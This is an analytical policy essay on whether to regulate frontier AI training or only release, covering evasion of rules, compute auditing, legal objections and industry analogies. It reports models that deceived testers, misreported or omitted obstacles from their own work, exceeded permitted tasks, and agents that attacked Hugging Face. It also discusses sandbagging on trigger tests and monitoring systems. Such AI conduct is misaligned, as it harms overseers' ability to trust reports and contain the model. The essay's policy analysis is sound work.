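Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to go further. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in force. Casar wrote in response to Amodei's essay that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

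The ban would be hard to apply because nobody can reliably predict before a training run whether the model will surpass people. Officials would need a substitute, most likely a cap on computation, which they would have to keep lowering as algorithms improved.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. Lifland disagrees about how much time safety will take. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, longer than any American lead over China allows, so he would pause now and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Domestic rules may be enough if Amodei is right that a few extra months of careful work can make the risk small, but no domestic rule can provide enough time if the work takes a decade.

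Other critics doubt that Amodei's rules would slow the industry much. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said they would not stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with many of the principles but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported contained none of them. He said that bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophe was imminent. His complaint doesn't weaken the principles, but it is a reason to watch what Anthropic lobbies for.

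Anthropic has also postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues meanwhile. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month.

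Voluntary restraint is also fragile. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A law would at least bind American companies equally.

Some supporters of pacing (deliberately controlling the speed of AI development) want to prepare for a slowdown without starting one yet. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend steps that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that unless someone works out enforcement in advance, policymakers will resort to a flawed version in a crisis.

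### Ways round the rules

Each kind of rule has its own weak point.

| Rule | Trigger | How an outsider could check | Backers | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a run | Planned computation above a threshold | Chip, cloud and electricity records | EU; US government from 2023 to 2025 | Stay just below the threshold |
| Risk assessment | Start of training or internal use | Compare it with what evaluators see | Amodei, Lifland | Write it vaguely |
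| Site security | Before a large run | Inspections and staged attacks | California's legislature in 2024, METR | Use a site nobody has inspected |
| Tests during the run | A set amount of computation or a new phase | Run the checkpoint | EU's Code, Amodei | Train the model to do badly on the test |
| Waiting period | A markedly stronger model, or any new one | Fingerprints and records of use | Amodei, AI Futures Project | Call the research "testing" or "safety" |
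| Licence or power to stop | A large run, or ability ahead of safeguards | Tests and inspections | Amodei, for a power to stop | Dispute the level of ability |
| Cap, pause or ban | A legal date or limit | Records of how chips are used | AI Futures Project, Sanders and Casar | Train abroad |

A waiting period is especially easy to evade if it begins when a model is "finished". Northlight could run reinforcement learning all year and let its researchers use each week's checkpoint, saying that Lumen was still in training. The law could instead allow research only with weights whose fingerprint was filed at least 75 days earlier. Northlight could still file a new checkpoint every day, but its researchers would always be using a version of Lumen at least 75 days old. Outside testers could not examine 365 checkpoints a year, so they would have to test a random sample and the checkpoints with the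 biggest improvements.

A company could also avoid a rule that covers only "markedly stronger" models by improving its models in small steps. Suppose the law applies to any model that scores more than 3 points above its predecessor on an index of ability. Northlight could release six internal versions, each 2.5 points better than the last, and gain 15 points without ever waiting. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the strongest model that had already completed a wait. The second version would then be 5 points above that model and would have to wait.

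The score itself would still be open to dispute. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger the rule. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks and checking the company's work for signs of deliberate underperformance. Requiring a wait for every new model would avoid the dispute, but it would also delay minor updates that pose no new danger.

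Moving the work abroad is harder to prevent. A law could apply to an American company wherever it trains, so Northlight couldn't escape by renting a data centre overseas, but it could not easily bind a foreign company. Amodei would therefore block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but it thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying their models and methods. That would be enough time for a 90-day wait, though probably not for a pause of several years.

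### What chips and data centres can reveal

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. A regulator that knows how many chips a company has can calculate the maximum amount of computation it could have done.

Suppose Northlight has 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In a 90-day quarter they can perform about 1.56 × 10^26 operations. Northlight says it used 1.2 × 10^26 of these to serve customers. If that is true, only 3.6 × 10^25 remain, so it can't have completed a secret run of 10^26 operations on those chips that quarter.

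An auditor can check the claim against Northlight's customer bills. A model with 400 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10^11 operations to process one token, so Northlight should have billed for roughly 150 trillion tokens. If it billed for only 50 trillion, about 8 × 10^25 operations are unexplained. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since chips often work less efficiently when they serve customers, but Northlight would have to account for it.

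It is harder to tell what kind of work the chips did. In pre-training, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while a customer service sends many separate answers out of the building. An auditor can often distinguish the two by measuring network traffic. Reinforcement learning is harder to identify because much of it involves generating attempts at tasks, which looks like answering customers. The auditor then has to find out whether the outputs left the company or went back into training.

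In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed a way to check a developer's account of a training run. The developer keeps saved copies of the weights and a record of the data and settings it used between them. An inspector chooses some of the steps between saved copies, repeats the computation for each and checks whether it produces the next copy. Suppose Northlight divides Lumen's run into 10,000 equal steps and falsifies 5 per cent of them. An inspector who repeats 50 steps at random has a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one false step, using 0.5 per cent of the computation in the original run. The method can't reveal an undeclared run on chips that inspectors don't know about.

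The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors backed by government penalties, perhaps with software that proves what a machine has run, should be enough for rules within one country. An agreement between the United States and China would need stronger checks, such as tamper-resistant network monitors, because a government could interfere with its own data centres or hide some from inspectors.

Chip records work best for enforcing notice, caps and pauses, which concern large amounts of computation. They are much less useful for enforcing a waiting period. A researcher could ask Lumen for one good idea for training its successor, and the answer might use less computation than a customer's request for help with a spreadsheet. To catch that, an auditor has to read records of what people asked Lumen to do.

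## What is the case for regulating release only?

An opinion essay in Observer argues that companies should keep developing stronger models without restraint, but that each model needs thorough testing before it is widely released. It compares AI companies with drug laboratories, which may work on dangerous compounds but must test a medicine for safety before it reaches pharmacies. Several separate arguments support regulating only release, and some of them are stronger against certain training rules than against others.

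### Harm needs users, and testers need a model

Release changes who can use a model. Suppose Northlight has 3,000 employees, whom it knows by name and can dismiss, and 300 million customers. If one person in a million would use Lumen to attack a hospital, about 300 customers would do so, while the chance that Northlight has even one such employee is about 0.3 per cent. On these figures, a check at release covers nearly all deliberate misuse.

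The calculation leaves out harm that no user intends. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and the main model in that attack never reached a customer. OpenAI has since deactivated it, according to Fortune (2026). A company can also run far more copies of a model than it has staff. OpenAI acted as if the danger began before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August, four weeks before Astra's release, the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

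Testers can examine a finished model but not a plan, and forecasts of particular dangerous skills are poor. This is a good reason not to license models before they exist, but it is not an argument against inspecting the training site or testing a checkpoint.

Some sceptics of regulation accept this. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the technology writer Lorica (2026) says an AI catastrophe is unlikely and prefers applying existing laws to each industry's use of AI. Yet he considers security rules for training the least controversial of the current proposals. He would also support giving independent evaluators access to internal models and requiring companies to report serious incidents involving those models.

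Lorica also doubts that public use of a model would reveal the risks of giving it access to a company's research tools and training systems. The same doubt applies to a release test. If testers examine the version of Lumen that customers will get, with its filters and limited permissions, they learn little about what Lumen might do when Northlight's researchers let it edit the training code.

### Freedom of research and the power of the state

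Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to California's SB 1047 in 2024 because it would regulate research and development. Researchers try many ideas and drop most of them, and nobody knows in advance which will work. If every experiment needed a permit, researchers would choose the ones that officials found easy to understand. The loss would also be hard to see, because nobody would know which discoveries had been missed.

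Most proposals wouldn't require a permit for every experiment. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP exempts a run a thousandth that size, and even a large laboratory starts only a few runs above the threshold in a year. But the objection applies to rules that require officials to classify research, because an inspector who had to do this every week would be supervising ordinary research. Lorica, for example, asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results.

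In April 2026 Dean Ball objected to licensing as "too deep a concentration of power over too fundamental and diffuse a technology". A drug regulator decides about one medicine at a time, but an agency that licensed AI models would affect banking, science, journalism and war. If it also controlled training, it would decide which abilities came to exist. It could favour companies friendly to the government, or delay a model until the developer changed what the model said about politics.

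But Ball was writing about licensing in general, including licensing at release. The US government took Fable 5 off the market without any rule on training. The August framework also concerns access before release, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system. Conner wrote that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Leaving training unregulated has therefore not kept the government's power small. Published criteria, deadlines and quick access to a court would limit that power at any stage.

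Power over training carries an extra danger because perhaps only the company would know if officials quietly refused to let a run begin. When officials withdraw a model from sale, millions of users notice and journalists ask why. A law that let the government stop a training run would therefore need to make it publish each order, even if it had to leave out technical details.

### Small companies and foreign rivals

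Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning team, said in 2023 that some large technology companies were encouraging fear of AI because they would rather not compete with open-source developers. Rules favour large companies when the cost of complying is fixed. If an inspection and its paperwork cost $20 million, that is 2 per cent of a $1 billion training budget but 20 per cent of a $100 million one.

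Thresholds based on spending or revenue protect the smallest developers, but a company just above the threshold still pays as much as the largest ones. Rules on the training site could burden such a company less than expected, because small developers mostly rent their computing. If an agency certified a cloud company's data centre once, all the tenants could share the cost. The cost of testing finished models is harder to share because each model needs its own tests. The cost to smaller developers may therefore be a stronger argument against testing at release than against regulating the training site.

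The objection about foreign competitors is stronger. A country can require every model sold there to pass a test, wherever it was trained, but it cannot send inspectors to a data centre in Hangzhou. Rules on training would therefore bind domestic developers but not their foreign rivals. China also seems unlikely to adopt matching limits soon. Observer reports that China has voiced concern that American calls to slow down are a coordinated attempt to stop it catching up.

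How much this matters depends on how much a rule slows the company. A cap on computing power or a pause of several years could let a rival take the lead. A sealed training cluster with good monitoring causes much less delay, and it helps protect the lead by making the weights harder to steal. It would also protect organisations like Hugging Face from accidents at American companies, whatever Chinese companies did.

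### Opposition to any compulsory test

Some people reject compulsory testing even at release. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave one reason in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024): whether a model's answer does harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. The same polite email can be an honest advertisement or part of a fraud, depending on where its link leads. They concluded that defences belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email filters.

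Narayanan and Kapoor are right that testing a model can't replace the outside defences they favour, but a model may help people defeat those defences. One such defence is the screening that companies making DNA to order do to catch dangerous sequences. SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could evade commercial screening software, and a version without safeguards scored 69.8 per cent (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). A benchmark score doesn't show that anyone could obtain a pathogen this way, but the people who run the screening need to know about the result, ideally before release.

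Another objection is that the science changes too fast to put into law. Ball wrote in June that a safety standard produced the next day might be irrelevant by September. He also argued in his Hyperdimensional essay that nobody could have designed computer security when software was new, before people had used and attacked it. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute. An agency can replace a test much more quickly than a legislature can, as AISI did when it built "Zero Energy" because its older networks had become too easy.

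Restricting release also raises a constitutional objection in the United States. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", a rule that stops people from publishing until an official approves. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that it generally protects what AI models write too, partly because people have a right to receive information. If model weights count as speech, a law that forbids Northlight to post Lumen's weights online until the NSA is satisfied looks much like a prior restraint.

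The government would answer that it is regulating what the model does. Nobody reads weights to learn an author's opinion, and a program that breaks into a water utility is dangerous whatever it expresses. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), by Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that even the text a model produces falls outside the First Amendment, because it doesn't communicate any person's message. The question is far from settled, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

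If courts treated a model as speech, they might still allow a review with strict safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to act by a short fixed deadline and to prove their case, and it required a prompt court decision. Gottheimer's bill has a deadline, but according to the published descriptions, the developer would have to start any lawsuit.

This constitutional objection is strongest against a ban on publishing weights. It is weaker against a requirement to keep a training cluster off the internet, which resembles ordinary industrial safety law, so someone persuaded by the objection has a reason to prefer a check on training to one on release. Another way to avoid the objection would be to make public money conditional on passing the test. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested in May that companies whose models failed a review should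 lose eligibility for government contracts, according to CNA. A company that didn't want such contracts could ignore that penalty, though the group also wanted enforceable requirements.

### Do other industries leave the laboratory alone?

An American drug company needs clearance well before it sells anything, though the comparison with medicines appeals to people because the regulator seems to check the product and leave research alone. The company must apply to the FDA before the first human trial, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. An ethics board must also approve the trial. The company needs a separate approval to sell the drug, usually years later. Chemists can still invent compounds and test them in glassware without asking the FDA.

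Gottheimer's bill uses almost the same mechanism, since a developer could go ahead if the NSA missed its deadline. But the FDA's 30-day review comes before anyone takes the drug, while the NSA's review would come before the public could buy the model.

Aircraft makers can design an aeroplane and run its engines on the ground without a flight permit. The manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before a prototype flies, and must carry out the test flights over open water or thinly populated areas. The FAA approves the design later, when it issues a type certificate.

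For nuclear reactors, the first permission comes earlier still. American power companies traditionally needed a construction permit, which they could get with a preliminary design, and then an operating licence for the finished plant. Since 1989 they have also been able to apply for both at once. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld a construction permit for a plant near Detroit, although the regulator wasn't yet certain that the reactor could run safely. The court reasoned that the regulator would make the final safety finding before the plant operated. Justice William Douglas dissented, warning that once a company had spent millions, the momentum would be on its side and no agency would want to be responsible for a useless building. The plant opened, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted.

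Douglas's warning applies to any rule that doesn't require testing until a model is finished. By then Northlight may have spent $1 billion on Lumen, and an official who blocks its release will have to explain why that money was wasted.

Some research on pathogens needs permission before it starts. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous agents must register with the US government and get its approval before doing a few kinds of experiment, such as making some agents resistant to the drugs doctors use against them. In 2017 the health department also began a special review of proposals that might produce a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen, before deciding whether to fund them. That review covered only work the department funded, so a similar rule wouldn't cover AI companies that train models with investors' money.

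| Activity | What it has in common with AI training | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| First human trial of a drug | People outside the laboratory face a product whose effects nobody fully knows | A trial exposes volunteers who have agreed; an escaped agent attacks strangers |
| Test flight | An accident can hurt bystanders, so the test needs a safe place | A prototype can't copy itself, and its test lasts hours |
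| Building a reactor | The developer spends a great deal before anyone can test the result | A reactor without fuel is harmless while workers build it; a model gains abilities during training |
| Pathogen research | The work itself creates the danger, and the result can escape or be stolen | Biologists usually choose the trait they add; a model may become good at hacking as a by-product |

So the claim is false as people usually state it, but a weaker version is true, since regulators mostly leave early research alone and step in when outsiders could get hurt. With AI, outsiders could get hurt before release. Pre-training on a closed cluster is fairly similar to chemistry in glassware, apart from the risk of theft. Reinforcement learning in which agents run code on networked machines is more like a test flight, because a mistake in the settings can give the agents access to a stranger's computer.

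Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the medical comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as government licensing of a product based at least partly on required experiments. They thought simply copying this system would work badly for frontier AI because it is hard to say what the product is, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, the harms can spread beyond the people who use the model, and several companies may share the work of building and deploying it.

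The first reason applies to Lumen, which Northlight may change every month, whereas a pill has the same chemical formula ten years after its trial. But all four problems also affect tests at release, so the paper doesn't particularly support a release-only rule. Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests first. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, similarly concluded in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that FDA-style rules suit some parts of the AI supply chain better than others.

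### What a delay costs, and who pays

Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, or about 122 days. During a wait of d days it then grows by a factor of:

2^(d/122)

The table compares this growth with two gaps between OpenAI's releases. The company released GPT-5.6 Sol widely on 9 July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, on 3 September, the date of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed after another 75 days.

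| Length of review | Growth in task length during the wait | Share of the 56-day gap | Share of the 75-day gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.08 times | 25% | 19% |
| 30 days | 1.19 times | 54% | 40% |
| 60 days | 1.41 times | 107% | 80% |
| 90 days | 1.67 times | 161% | 120% |

If a model can do ten-hour tasks when a review starts, the best models will be able to do tasks of almost 12 hours by the end of a 30-day review, and nearly 17 hours by the end of a 90-day one. With 60-day reviews, OpenAI would have had Astra ready before it could sell GPT-5.6 Sol.

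These figures can make the damage look larger than it is. If every model waits 30 days for review, each still comes out 56 days after the one before, as long as the testers can handle two at once. OpenAI can therefore release models at the same rate, and the public gets each one a month later, a delay that doesn't grow over time.

How much the developer loses by waiting for a review depends on whether its competitors must wait too. Suppose Lumen would add $20 million a day to Northlight's sales until a rival's model matches it, 90 days after Lumen is ready. Without a review, Northlight earns an extra $1.8 billion. If Northlight has to wait 30 days and the rival doesn't, Northlight loses a third of this, or $600 million. If the rival must wait 30 days too, Northlight still gets its full 90 days of extra sales but receives the money a month late, which costs it about $15 million at an interest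 rate of 10 per cent a year.

An uneven rule, such as the current American exemption for open-weight models, therefore costs a developer far more than an equal one. Prices do fall quickly once better models arrive. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI charges software developers 20 per cent less for GPT-6.2 Astra than it did for GPT-6 Astra, which was only 75 days older.

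Customers wait longer for new models under either kind of rule. A hospital that could have used Lumen to repair its software gets it a month later, and so does a chemist with a hard problem. Ball adds that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI services to almost the whole world. He thinks that if the government allowed only about a hundred companies to use the best models, investors might decide that the industry had built too much, and the energy and manufacturing firms that depend on its orders would suffer too. That worry is reasonable for long or open-ended restrictions, but a fixed delay of one month is unlikely to change the value of a data centre meant to last for decades.

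An outside review can delay release by less than its full length, because it can run during the weeks when developers test their own models. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and gave OpenAI its first findings four days later. It had found that one early version, with the separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1 per cent of requests for help in evading DNA screening. Previous models tested in this way had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

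The release came 22 days after first access. A legally required 30-day review would have delayed the launch by eight days if it had started at first access, and by 30 days if it had started only when OpenAI was ready to launch. Because SecureBio found the gap early, OpenAI could fix it while other work continued.

Reviews can overlap like this only if the model's weights stay the same. The versions that SecureBio examined used the same underlying checkpoint with different safeguards. If a developer retrains the model halfway through, the testers have to repeat much of their work. A law could start the testing period when the developer freezes the weights, let the developer keep adjusting the filters, and restart the period only if the weights change substantially. Outside testers would then work on the model while it was still private, even under a rule that regulates only release.

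### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

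The fault came partly from an improvement. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain said the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. A model that keeps trying is more useful, but it may also continue when it should stop and ask.

This is good evidence for people who want to regulate release. A check at the end stopped a nearly finished product, even though the timing was embarrassing and the launch would have earned the company money. Such a check may also influence training, since a developer that can't sell a deceptive model has a reason not to train one. But that incentive applies only to models the developer means to sell.

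OpenAI ran this check itself and set its own pass mark. A compulsory check might not have caught the same problem. The dangers that MeriTalk lists for the NSA's reviews under Gottheimer's bill don't include a model misreporting its own work, so the agency could have cleared GPT-6.1 Astra despite the fault that made OpenAI hold it back.

The decision also left the model in existence. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian report of the Wall Street Journal's account, says that OpenAI intended to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. That may be sensible, because the faults could have come from post-training, and retraining a sound base is much cheaper than starting again. But a ban on release would not have required anyone outside OpenAI to check whether post-training was the cause, guard the weights or watch how the staff used the model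 in the meantime. A different model had caused the incident of 20 September, and OpenAI said that its subsequent pause in training did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, a few days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's behaviour tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to one that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. The new model may well be much better than the one it replaced, but without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell how much the model improved and how much the company relaxed its standard.

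GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its safety policy. That ability matters most inside the company, where the model can work on its successors. Infobae reports that before OpenAI let more of its staff use the model for programming, it assessed the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments more thoroughly and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. thezvi credits OpenAI for acknowledging the "High" level and taking these steps, but doesn't expect them to be enough "if it mattered most". A law that covered only release would not have required any of these steps.
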